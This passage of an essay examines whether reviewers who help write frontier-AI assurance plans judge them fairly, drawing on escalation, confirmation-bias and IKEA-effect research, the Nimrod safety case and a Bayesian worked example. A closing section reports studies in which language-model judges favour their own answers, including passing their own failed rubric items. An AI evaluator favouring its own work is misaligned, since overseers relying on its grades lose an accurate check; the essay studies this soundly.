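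The closest parallel in this literature is probably in personnel management, because reviewers judge how well something has been done rather than deciding where money goes, as investors do. Schultze and colleagues summarise studies by Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman (1982) and by Schoorman (1988) in which people who had selected an applicant later rated that person's poor performance more favourably than people who had played no part in the selection.

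The sequence is much like that of a review. Somebody approves a candidate, later sees evidence of the candidate's work, and has to say whether it is good enough. The rater has not invested any money and does not do the work being rated. Schoorman's title calls the bias "an unintended consequence of supervisor participation in hiring decisions", and "participation" is a good description of what most reviewers who help write a plan do. A supervisor may be one of several people making a hiring decision, as a reviewer may be one of several people setting a threshold.

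Unlike an assurance plan, an employee is a person, and a supervisor may rate someone they hired generously out of affection or loyalty. Reviewers seldom feel that way about a threshold, though they may grow fond of the developer's staff, which is a separate bias. A supervisor who took part in the interviews may also know something that makes a poor first year look temporary, and leniency based on such knowledge could be reasonable. Similarly, a reviewer who attended the drafting meetings might know why an odd-looking test is sound.

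Schultze and colleagues also caution that neither study followed the ratings through to a decision, so an inflated rating might not lead to a promotion or prevent a dismissal. This limitation is less serious here because a judgement is what a reviewer is asked to produce. If an assessor writes that a plan was adequate, a board or regulator may act on that judgement without examining the tests.

The position a person took in the original discussion may also matter. A supervisor who argued for a different candidate and lost has no choice to justify, and may even be quick to notice the chosen candidate's faults. The gpt-oss assessors whose recommendations OpenAI rejected were in a similar position. A record of reviewers' involvement should therefore include who supported which provisions, though drafters may be reluctant to keep one.

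Researchers have also looked for escalation among bankers with bad loans and among internal auditors. Their work is closer to a reviewer's than a student's decision about an imaginary investment is.

### Several authors, one plan

In Staw's scenario, one person makes the first choice. An assurance plan may have a dozen contributors, including the developer's engineers, who usually write most of it. A reviewer who made two suggestions can sincerely feel that the plan is mainly someone else's.

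Research on groups gives some support to the idea that sharing a decision dilutes responsibility. People in groups tend to feel less responsible for bad consequences than people who act alone. Observers also hold each participant less responsible as the number of participants grows. If reviewers defend a plan to justify themselves, sharing its authorship should weaken that motive. It should also leave them with less face to lose.

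But even partial responsibility can affect people. Schultze and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for the future of the funded division, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who had chosen the division averaged between 8.2 and 8.5, depending on the experiment, and those who had inherited it averaged between 6.0 and 7.5. Those who had inherited it were about to decide on the next investment, so it's natural that they felt responsible too. In three of the experiments, this fairly modest difference in felt responsibility went with a clear difference in reinvestment.

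Sharing a decision could remove much of the effect if it lowers a co-author's sense of responsibility by a couple of points. But a conscientious co-author may feel as responsible as a sole author would. People in the same position also differ in how much discomfort they feel about a failing choice, which helps predict how much they reinvest. The number of authors on a plan doesn't show which of them would be troubled if it were failing.

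Groups also escalate their commitment to earlier decisions. When members share responsibility, they may feel less responsible for bad consequences, which gives them less reason to defend the plan but also less reason to look for its flaws. Experimenters have found that groups can make riskier choices than individuals, which is a concern when a committee decides whether a dangerous capability needs another round of tests.

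Shared authorship of a plan can also hide the fact that one person wrote a particular part. Suppose five reviewers approve a plan for testing hacking ability, and one of them wrote the section on how hard the testers must try to bring that ability out. If somebody later challenges the section, the other four will probably turn to its author, who knows most about it but is also the only one who bears undivided responsibility for it. To benefit from shared responsibility, the team would have to ask someone else first.

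### Reputation in place of money

The comparison with investors is weaker because a reviewer who approves a weak plan does not put more money into it. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) re-examined Staw's idea using experimental economics and varied whether bad news came with a financial loss. Participants' reactions to bad news depended on whether it was linked to a loss and whether they had been responsible for the original investment. If financial loss contributes to escalation, reviewers with no money at stake should be less prone to it.

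Loss framing is the explanation that applies least well to reviewers. An investor who puts in another $10 million might recover the first $10 million, but a reviewer who defends a faulty test recovers nothing, though it may take longer for anyone to notice the fault. Self-justification and a continuing preference for the original choice don't depend on the chance of recovering money. Białek and colleagues cite research on doctors who, with none of their own money at stake, continue a treatment that isn't working even though they would not start it on another patient with identical symptoms.

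It may in one respect be easier for a reviewer than for an investor to persist with an earlier decision. The investor has to spend more money, and the sum appears in the accounts. A reviewer only has to leave a sentence in the plan unchanged. Changing it means reopening an agreement, explaining why the earlier advice was wrong and possibly delaying a product.

Participants in these experiments also saw that their division was losing money before they had to decide anything, whereas a test with a blind spot usually gives the reviewer favorable results. Escalation research therefore offers little evidence about whether a co-author will look for a flaw that nobody has reported. It applies better once someone has raised an objection, such as the new prompting method in the invented example.

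Reviewers' job is to find fault, which also gives them a reason to change their minds that Staw's students lacked. A reviewer who exposes a serious weakness in a plan may gain standing with other researchers, and one who expects an outsider to find the weakness anyway would be better off reporting it first. METR was frank about the weaknesses of its GPT-5.6 Sol measurement, and this probably didn't harm its reputation.

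Reviewers who report a weakness in a plan are less certain to gain in reputation when the weakness is in their own contribution. Some people may praise their honesty, but the developer may wonder why it spent three months running tests they had recommended. Dorison and colleagues found that people trust those who persist, although they did not study safety reviewers. A developer that has built its schedule around an agreed plan has good reason to value consistency, while the public has more reason to value a correction. Concern for reputation could therefore lead reviewers either to admit the weakness or to stand by the plan, depending on whose opinion they care about and who is paying for the next review.

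Some proposed remedies are meant to change this incentive by holding people accountable for how they made a decision rather than how it turned out, but FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a failed replication of that idea too.

Students in the laboratory also learn how their division fared within minutes of choosing it, whereas a reviewer may have months between approving a plan and judging the results. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), whose replication FORRT lists as mixed, found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of their two experiments. If that means an earlier choice influences people less over time, the delay would help reviewers. But a reviewer may spend those months explaining the plan to colleagues and defending it in meetings, which the students never have to do.

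Schultze and colleagues' fourth experiment would not be hard to run on actual reviewers. Co-authors of a plan and equally qualified newcomers could each rate the same objections, some strong and some deliberately weak, before talking to one another. If co-authors rated the objections lower, including the strong ones, that would be much better evidence of reviewer commitment than studies in which students allocate a hypothetical $20 million. The experiment should also include people who have no verdict to give, to check whether the newcomers were the ones rating unfairly.

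## Reading new evidence through an agreed argument

People who have accepted the argument for a plan can misjudge evidence about it, even if they had no part in choosing the plan. Confirmation bias, the habit of favouring what one already believes, is enough to cause this. By the time the results arrive, reviewers who helped write an assurance plan usually believe in it, and so do some who only read it and agreed.

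That belief can influence which evidence a reviewer requests and how much weight they give to unwelcome results. Some questions may also never come up because nobody who worked on the plan thought of them.

### Asking for evidence

An evaluation plan is partly a list of evidence to collect. If it calls for scores on 40 hacking tasks, records of the runs and a description of how the testers prompted the model, a conscientious reviewer will ask for all of these and check them. But the reviewer can do this very well without requesting anything that would reveal a fault in the list.

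Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for a decision searched fairly among reports for and against it, but the experimenters had given them both sides. A reviewer often has to work out the opposing case themselves.

Railway auditors seem to have seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate once somebody had accepted it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, the English judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled evidence that Major Holden, a former railway inspector, gave to the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Holden said that auditors tended to chase paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground. He thought they might lack the skill, or might believe that their job was only to check compliance with the accepted safety case.

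Holden was one experienced witness, and he didn't count how many audits showed the habit he described. But he was describing reviewers, and they can have this habit even if they didn't write the document they are working from. Auditors use an accepted document to decide what to look at, and looking at those things takes up the time they have.

### Weighing unwelcome results

The best-known experiment on how people weigh contrary evidence is *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and believed it deterred murder, while the other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Each student read about two made-up studies. The first compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the second compared neighbouring states with and without it. For half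 the students, the first study found a deterrent effect and the second found the opposite. The experimenters swapped the results for the other half.

The students rated how well the researchers had carried out each study, on a scale from −8 to +8. Supporters of the death penalty gave an average of 1.5 to the study that found deterrence and −1.6 to the one that didn't. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Because of the swap, real differences in method quality can't explain this pattern.

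Someone with good grounds for a belief is right to check a contrary finding more carefully, since it is more likely than most to be mistaken. Lord and colleagues accepted this, but they objected to the students then treating their ratings of the studies as new support for the belief that had produced those ratings. After reading one study on each side, both groups reported holding their original views more strongly.

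The students themselves reported how their views had changed. Later experimenters who measured attitudes before and after have often failed to find such hardening, so the lopsided ratings are the safer result to rely on. The experiment also had no neutral readers, so it is hard to tell which group strayed further from a fair assessment. The students were defending long-held political opinions, whereas a reviewer may have held a view about a test threshold for only six months.

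### What a discount does to a verdict

A small calculation shows why it matters if a reviewer gives contrary evidence too little weight. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a plan is adequate, which is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Then a new piece of evidence arrives. Its likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the plan is adequate, divided by the probability of seeing it if the plan is inadequate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, the reviewer multiplies the old odds by this ratio. An exponent, w, can represent a reviewer who discounts contrary evidence:

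posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^w

When w is 1, the evidence gets its full weight. When w is 0, the reviewer ignores it.

In the invented example, a new way of prompting the model raised its score from 12% to 31%. Suppose such a discovery is 20 times as likely if the plan was inadequate as if it was adequate, a likelihood ratio of 1/20. A reviewer who gives this evidence full weight multiplies the prior odds of 9 by 1/20 to get 0.45, so the probability that the plan is adequate falls to 0.45/1.45, or 31%. If w is 0.5, the evidence counts as only about 4.5 to 1 against the plan, which leaves odds of about 2 to 1 in its favour, a probability of 67%.

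| w | Weight the reviewer in effect gives the evidence | Probability that the plan is adequate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 against | 31% |
| 0.8 | 11 to 1 against | 45% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 against | 67% |
| 0.25 | 2.1 to 1 against | 81% |
| 0 | None | 90% |

These values of w are illustrative. Nobody has measured w for safety reviewers, and there is no sound way to convert the rating gaps that Schultze and colleagues found into an exponent.

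In this example, the verdict changes when w is about 0.73, so a reviewer could give the evidence nearly three-quarters of its proper weight and still think the plan more likely adequate than not. They would be a fair amount less confident than before, and would probably feel that they had been open-minded.

The formula also shows how mixed evidence could strengthen an opinion. Suppose the reviewer receives a second result, 20 to 1 in the plan's favour, and gives it full weight. A fair reviewer would be back at 90%, because the two results cancel out. The reviewer who had halved the exponent on the bad result would be nearly 98% sure.

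But two reviewers can reach different verdicts on the same evidence without either of them discounting it. A newcomer who began at 50% and gave the prompting result full weight would end at about 5%, far below the fair-minded co-author's 31%. A co-author who ended at 67% might also have given it full weight, after starting out nearly 98% sure. To distinguish discounting from a confident start, somebody would have to ask the reviewers how sure they were before the objection arrived. Extreme initial confidence may also be a fault, but one in how the reviewers first judged the plan.

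### Hearing the conclusion first

Auditors are a closer parallel to reviewers than students are. In *Predecisional Distortion of Evidence as a Consequence of Real-Time Audit Review*, Wilks (2002) gave practising auditors a case in which they had to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the view of the partner, the senior person in charge of the audit, before they evaluated the evidence. Others learned it afterwards, but before they gave their overall judgement.

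Auditors who heard the partner's view first saw the evidence as more consistent with it, and their overall judgements were also closer to it.

Both groups of auditors knew the partner's view by the time they gave an overall judgement, so both had a reason to please the partner. A wish to please therefore can't easily account for the whole difference between them. The auditors who heard the view early seem to have read the evidence differently. It's also possible that those who heard it late didn't want to contradict the ratings they had already given.

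The auditors in this experiment had not designed the audit or written the partner's opinion. An assurance plan could have a similar effect on anyone who reads it before the results, since it already states the conclusion of its argument. Unlike a co-author, a fresh reviewer could in principle read the results first, though test results are hard to interpret without knowing what they were supposed to show.

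METR was in a similar position in its 2025 pilot, when it could read an internal Anthropic verdict before completing its own. The Anthropic team was not METR's boss, so the pressure to agree was presumably weaker than in Wilks's experiment. But part of the effect Wilks was looking for comes from knowing a conclusion early, and that part might occur even without a boss.

### Questions nobody put in the plan

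Setting w to 1 does not make up for evidence that nobody has collected. The invented plan did not require testers to keep trying better prompts, so the model would have scored 12% whether or not a better prompt existed. The likelihood ratio on that point was therefore 1, and the score should not have changed the reviewer's confidence that no better prompt would turn up, though it may have felt reassuring.

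A reviewer can miss a problem with the plan without being swayed by money, pride or friendship. Someone who didn't think of repeated prompting while commenting on the draft in spring is not much more likely to think of it while reading the results in autumn. The same reviewer might willingly condemn the plan if somebody pointed out the problem.

Aviation offers some evidence of how much harm omissions can do. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its safety requirements, from requirements validation, which establishes that those requirements deal with all the hazards. By their account, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, and investigators have traced all the failures to requirements validation. They cite the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737, whose engineers had not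 dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor feeding an automatic control system called MCAS.

A reviewer who compares test results with an agreed plan is doing something like verification. Deciding whether the plan was sufficient is closer to requirements validation, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of the process. Their account shows that an industry can become extremely good at checking systems against its documents and still lose aircraft because of what was missing from those documents. It doesn't show that the people who missed the hazards had also reviewed their own work.

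Tim Kelly, who did much of the early work on safety cases at the University of York, warned that familiar arguments can narrow a reviewer's thinking. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written for people who manage the safety of British military aircraft, summarises his warning. Reviewers should ask whether a safety case makes the arguments that the system needs, or forces the system's problems into a structure that somebody accepted before. The manual adds that it is easy to think only about the risks already on the page. Frontier developers who reuse last year's evaluation plan for this year's model may miss new risks in the same way, and so may the reviewers who approved that plan.

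### Leveson's criticism and the claim about regulators

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she uses the term narrowly, to mean an argument about why a system is safe. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, summarises her objection that people who write such arguments start from the conclusion that the system is safe enough, look for evidence that supports it, and tend to ignore evidence that doesn't.

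Leveson's concern is compatible with the rule that a safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. The rule determines who has to persuade whom, while Leveson is concerned with how the job of persuading affects the people who do it. A developer may know that the burden of proof is theirs and spend two years gathering only favourable evidence to meet it.

Hawkins presents the objection as one about authors. A stronger claim, about reviewers, came up on a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, wrote that Leveson had suggested that safety cases lead regulators to think like the people presenting the evidence, when they ought to act as adversaries. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked in reply why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the designated engineering representatives of civil aviation didn't suffer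 badly from it. The American aviation regulator authorises these engineers to approve technical work on its behalf, and many of them work for manufacturers.

Ladkin had a point, since civil aviation has a very good safety record and relies on reviewers who are close to the developers. But the record doesn't show how fairly those reviewers weigh evidence. If Bloomfield and Rushby are right, the industry's checks are strongest where there are detailed requirements to check against. Frontier AI has far fewer such requirements, so reviewers have more room to see what they expect to see.

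A contributor to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, insisted that because confirmation bias is a psychological phenomenon, critics have to show that it occurs in individual assessors faced with a safety case. Wilks comes closest to meeting this reasonable demand, but his auditors were judging a company's prospects, not a safety argument. We can't infer how a trained assessor will behave from a general human tendency or a badly written safety case.

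### The Nimrod safety case

Much of the criticism of safety cases is based on the loss of one aircraft. On 2 September 2006, XV230, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The flaws in the design had existed for decades.

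The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave judged that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, the people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

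The Military Aviation Authority lists some of the results:

- The authors claimed that a fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment where the fire later broke out. The compartment had neither.
- They wrote that the hot-air duct was in use only while the engines were starting, but crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988.

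The second error shows what can happen when nobody asks for the right evidence. Any crew member could have corrected it. But the personnel at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, did not help draw up the safety case, and Haddon-Cave says very few of them knew it existed.

The first error could also have misled a later reader. According to the manual, a false claim that a fire would be put out could discourage people from thinking harder about the fire. A reviewer who trusted that entry would have had one less reason to ask about the duct.

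BAE Systems responded to the inquiry by saying that the cause of the accident would never finally be determined, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The errors about the fire suppression system and the duct were errors regardless of what caused the accident.

#### The adviser that didn't read the reports

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser and had not written the argument, so in principle it was close to being a fresh reviewer. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent an inadequately briefed person to a critical handover meeting, and approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports.

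Nobody at QinetiQ read the evidence, so they can't have weighed it unfairly, though this is sometimes treated as an example of confirmation bias. The shared belief that the Nimrod was safe may help to explain why nobody felt a need to read it. There were other reasons for the failure, though. Haddon-Cave described QinetiQ's approach as lax and compliant. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that later proved fatal, and deliberately didn't disclose the scale of this at the handover. QinetiQ's failure is good evidence that keeping a reviewer away from the drafting isn't enough, but we can learn almost nothing from it about reviewers who took part.

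The Ministry's project team is more relevant to co-authorship, though critics of safety cases seldom dwell on it. The team accepted BAE Systems' work, then completed the last phase of the safety case itself by deciding how to handle the remaining hazards. It classed the one that later proved fatal as tolerable. The team was therefore both reviewer and author, and it had some reason not to find serious problems in work it had already accepted. But Haddon-Cave blamed sloppiness, complacency and a willingness to leave the thinking to others. A team that reads reports carelessly before accepting them may well read them carelessly afterwards, even if its earlier decision has no influence on it.

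### What defenders of safety cases reply

Haddon-Cave thought engineers should keep using safety cases. In his 2017 speech he called them invaluable when people use them properly, and he had earlier recommended renaming them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also wanted the regulator and the armed services to draw them up in-house, with a major role for the crews and maintainers. This would have brought in people who knew how the duct worked, but it might also have made the regulator less willing to challenge an argument it had helped write. The Military Aviation Authority's manual now describes the operator as the owner of the safety case and stresses that somebody else needs to challenge it.

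Some engineers reply that confirmation bias affects every method of regulation. One practitioner, who had worked on a three-year rail project, called it a natural human failing in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, the 2014 discussion to which Ladkin also contributed. They are probably right, but that doesn't justify any particular method. Leveson objects that asking for an argument in favour of safety makes the bias worse.

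Evidence can still overcome an author's expectations. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer recalls preparing a safety case for an emergency door release on a passenger train. An official inquiry had recommended the device, and the engineer expected to show that it made the train safer. The evidence showed that it increased the risk, so the engineer could not support the intended claim. The story is encouraging, but people are more likely to tell stories like this than ones in which the author's expectations prevailed. The engineer was an author of the safety case, and Hobbs (2015) was also interested in people who write safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* reports his experiment on whether the notation people use to set out a safety argument influences its structure.

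Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, call complacency and confirmation bias the primary hazards in assurance, and they extend the warning to people who review and use the arguments. Much of their answer is to treat evidence more sceptically, including by using defeaters and arguing for the opposite conclusion. They would ask how much a result adds to what people already believed, and whether it would support the opposite claim just as well. That is close to asking for a likelihood ratio. A reviewer who had asked this about the 12% score would have noticed that it was weak evidence about untried prompts.

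#### The York method

Hawkins, who works at the University of York, proposes a method that requires authors to criticise their own safety argument as they build it. Authors usually finish a safety case and then hand it to somebody else to criticise, which he thinks encourages them to think only about its strengths.

He illustrates this with an insulin pump. The authors first propose one level of the argument, which is that the pump is safe enough because they have dealt with each hazard in the hazard log (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection). Before going further, they have to look for reasons why this might be wrong. They notice that the log may be incomplete, and they find a report of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. They then choose how to respond, perhaps by rebutting the challenge, changing the argument or the design, or monitoring the pump in use. In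 this case they add allergic reactions to the log and the argument, explain why the log should now be complete, and set up a way for users to report new hazards. They finish this before moving down to the next level, where they repeat the process.

Without that step, an argument that dealt perfectly with all three hazards could have looked finished. The method is therefore meant to catch missing questions as well as biased weighing. It still depends on somebody thinking of the challenge, and in the example, reports were available from pumps already in use. Developers of a new frontier model have much less such experience to draw on.

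Hawkins also wants authors to record the challenges they have answered, so that readers can see they considered them. This should help a reviewer who has the same doubt, but it might hinder one with a different doubt, because a long list of answered objections gives the impression that somebody has already thought of everything.

The pump is a simplified illustration, and Hawkins leaves validation on more complex systems to future work. Nobody yet knows whether the method reduces confirmation bias in authors, let alone in reviewers. In *Safety Cases*, Hawkins and his colleagues Habli and Alexander had already warned that industry could make its practice worse by adopting new techniques without evidence that they work. They also describe the McDermid Square, a rule of thumb that engineers need more evidence and more independence as the problem and the solution become less familiar, and both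 are unfamiliar in frontier AI.

The York method has a separate stage for independent review, partly because these reviewers may know of contrary evidence from elsewhere or notice unwritten assumptions. Hawkins defines independent reviewers as people who were not actively involved in developing the safety case, and they may work for the developer. An outside assessor who had proposed the plan's 20% threshold probably would not qualify, but an employee who had never seen the plan could.

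## Valuing what one has helped to make

People tend to value something more because they made it, changed it or think of it as theirs. This ownership effect does not depend on bad news, so a reviewer who helped write an assurance plan might overrate it as early as the day both sides sign. Responsibility for a decision, by contrast, matters most once the decision has gone badly and people want to justify it.

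Overrating the plan at the start could change a co-author's later verdict even if they give every objection its full weight, because a more confident reviewer needs stronger evidence to change their mind. Nobody would then find anything wrong with how they handled the objections.

### Boxes, origami and Lego

The best-known experiments on this are in *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2011), which named the effect after the company whose furniture customers assemble at home. Some people assembled a storage box, and others inspected an identical finished one. Everyone then bid for the box. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price, which gave people a reason to bid what it was worth to them.

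Builders bid 63% more than people who had only inspected a box. The boxes were plain black and the instructions allowed no choices, so builders weren't paying for a design that suited their taste. Three more experiments used origami, Lego and, again, boxes.

| Object | Participants | Average bid by people who made it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage box | 52 | $0.78 | $0.48 from people who inspected a finished box |
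| Origami frog or crane | 106 | $0.23 | $0.05 from other people for the same origami; $0.27 for origami by experts |
| Lego set | 118 | $0.84 | $0.42 from the same people for a partner's set |
| Storage box | 39 | $1.46 | $0.59 from people who had to stop two steps before the end |

The origami experiment is the most useful for thinking about review, because the makers and the other bidders priced the same objects. The other bidders considered the frogs and cranes nearly worthless, while the makers valued them almost as highly as people valued the experts' work.

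The makers also seem to have sincerely believed that others would value their cranes as highly as they did. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid an average of 19 cents for their own cranes and guessed that a typical student would bid 21 cents. A reviewer with the same illusion about a plan would expect outsiders to agree with them, so asking whether they feel biased would reveal little.

People had to finish the job for the premium to appear. In the Lego experiment, participants who built a set and then took it apart bid 43 cents for their own set and 29 cents for their partner's, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. They had spent more time handling the pieces than the people who left their sets intact, so time and contact don't explain the premium. The last box experiment also supports this, but more weakly, because an unfinished box is a slightly worse product. Builders' bids for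 a storage box nearly doubled between the first experiment and the last, so the exact size of the premium is unreliable.

An assurance plan is finished when both sides sign it. If completion works the same way for documents, attachment would be strongest just after approval, and a reviewer who left while the text was still in dispute would feel less attached. Norton and colleagues also suggest that joint work may spread ownership across several people and weaken the effect on each, although they did not test this.

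#### Competence or ownership

Researchers disagree about why people value something more when they have made it. Mochon, Norton and Ariely, in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, emphasise that a finished product makes people feel capable. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) confirmed that people pay more for what they assemble, but attributed this to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own.

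If competence causes the attachment, the specialist who spent weeks drafting the test procedure should be the most attached to it. If a feeling of ownership is enough, a senior official who did none of the writing but refers to "our plan" could be just as attached.

### Which changes people accept

A plan is an idea rather than a physical object. In two experiments, Baer and Brown (2012), in *Blind in one eye*, studied how people respond when others suggest changes to ideas. People who felt that an idea was theirs were more willing to adopt suggestions that expanded it and more reluctant to adopt suggestions that shrank it. Washington University in St. Louis' *Let it go!* (2012) describes this reluctance as territorial.

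A critic of the invented plan for testing hacking ability could propose another round of prompting, which adds to the plan, or could argue that 40 tasks will never support a claim of inability and that the claim should be removed. Given Baer and Brown's findings, a co-author might welcome the first suggestion and resist the second, even though the second may be more important. So a long record of accepted amendments is fairly weak evidence that a co-author is open to criticism. It would be more informative to check whether any claim has ever been removed from the plan.

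Some changes are harder to classify. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% leaves the document the same length but lets fewer models pass, so a co-author could see it as either strengthening the plan or cutting it back. A finding that the plan was never sufficient is much easier to classify, because it removes the conclusion that the whole document was meant to support.

#### Engineers choosing between designs

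Choosing between design concepts is closer to technical review than bidding for Lego is. Among 110 engineering students, the men tended to select more of their own ideas, while the women tended to select more of their teammates'. The students also favoured their own ideas when those ideas were good, which makes it harder to call this bias, because an engineer whose concept is the best available ought to choose it.

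*Is Ownership Bias Bad?* examines this problem in workshops with 45 design professionals from two engineering companies. Earlier research had found that professionals prefer their own ideas, so training and experience evidently don't remove the preference. The workshops were meant to show how the preference depends on the quality of the ideas.

The same question arises with plans, because a reviewer who has improved a plan has good reason to think better of it than of the first draft. This is another reason to compare co-authors with fresh reviewers of the same final text.

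### How small a contribution is enough

Many reviewers only comment on a draft, and the developer accepts a few of their comments. Experiments on forecasting suggest that even this much involvement might matter. People often refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) rewarded people for accurate forecasts and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts.

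In three studies, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more likely to choose an algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when they could make only very limited changes.

An assessor who gets one paragraph reworded has also changed very little. If the result carries over, a developer could make reviewers more willing to accept a weak plan by adopting a few harmless comments, even without meaning to. The published list of adopted comments would then look like proof of a thorough review. OpenAI's list for gpt-oss, which also gives reasons for rejections, at least lets outsiders judge how much difference the adopted comments made.

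This comparison needs care, though. The people who accepted the algorithm made better forecasts as a result, so accepting it was wise. The experiments show that having a small say in something makes people less resistant to it, but not that it stops them noticing flaws. Lower resistance is useful when what people are offered is better than their own judgement, and harmful when it has a serious flaw.

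The cause may not be ownership either. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Massey and Simmons stress control. People chose the algorithm knowing they would be allowed to adjust it, but before they had done so. On that reading, the closest parallel is a reviewer who approves a plan because the developer has promised to consider changes later. Such a reviewer might become more critical once they can no longer make changes, whereas one who feels the plan is partly theirs would probably go on defending it.

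This wouldn't be difficult to test on reviewers. A developer could collect comments on a draft with a known flaw, adopt a trivial wording change from each of a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and send everyone the same final text. If the reviewers whose wording was adopted found the flaw less often, even a tiny share of authorship would be enough to make reviewers worse at finding flaws. The experiment would also need some reviewers who hadn't been asked for comments, because those whose suggestions the developer ignored might read the final text more harshly than usual.

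Adopting a reviewer's comments could also have a narrower effect than the forecasting experiments suggest. A reviewer who proposed a harder set of tasks may defend those tasks but feel no attachment to the rest of the plan. Some reviewers will be prouder of finding a gap than of the plan that now fills it, because their contribution was a criticism.

### Liking a plan and finding fault with it

Most of this research measures how much people like a thing or what they would pay for it. Nobody asked the people who built storage boxes to inspect them for loose joints. A builder might have bid 78 cents for a box and still accurately reported that one side was crooked. Reviewers have to report flaws of this kind in a plan, and being fond of the plan does not necessarily stop them.

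*MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) reports a preregistered experiment in which people who built an investment portfolio became more attached to it than people who had not built theirs. But they did not value it more highly or trade differently. The design excluded several other explanations, including actual ownership, the chance to customise the portfolio and anything people might have learned by building it.

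The difference may arise because investors can estimate what a portfolio will return, whereas the worth of a paper frog is mostly a matter of taste. Parts of an assurance plan are like the portfolio, because anyone can count the tasks or check whether the testers ran them as agreed. Whether the tasks resemble real attacks closely enough is more open to opinion, so a co-author's fondness for the plan could influence that judgment more.

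It also matters whether reviewers see the plan as theirs or the developer's. In some later experiments, people who assembled a product valued it little more if they didn't own it, although the box builders in the first experiment bid more for boxes they didn't yet own. Reviewers who see the plan as the developer's may be fairly safe from the effect, and limiting how much they draft might help them keep seeing it that way.

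The experiments make it quite likely that co-authors will like their plans more than outsiders do. There is much less evidence that they will miss more faults in those plans, and that evidence concerns students and small sums of money more than professional reviewers.

### AI systems as reviewers

Developers also use language models to grade answers, sometimes including the model's own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. Revealing the names slightly reduced the gap, so hiding authorship is not much of a safeguard. The cause may be a shared style or standard more than anything like pride. But physicians had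 not finished checking the answers, so it isn't clear whose rankings were more accurate. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a computer program could verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it wrongly if it was their own. Using panels of several models reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. Other controls make the problem look smaller. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified because those answers were better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared how often a model preferred its own inferior answer with how often it preferred another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only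 about 10% of the self-preference found by earlier methods remained, and uncertainty about hard questions seemed to explain most of the rest. They tested mainly older models, but *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with more recent ones, also found no strong pattern of models favouring their own family. Anyone who wants to use a model to review a plan it helped draft should therefore also test it on flawed plans by other authors, to see whether it favours its own work or is a poor reviewer in general.

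## Experiments on auditors who judge work they helped design

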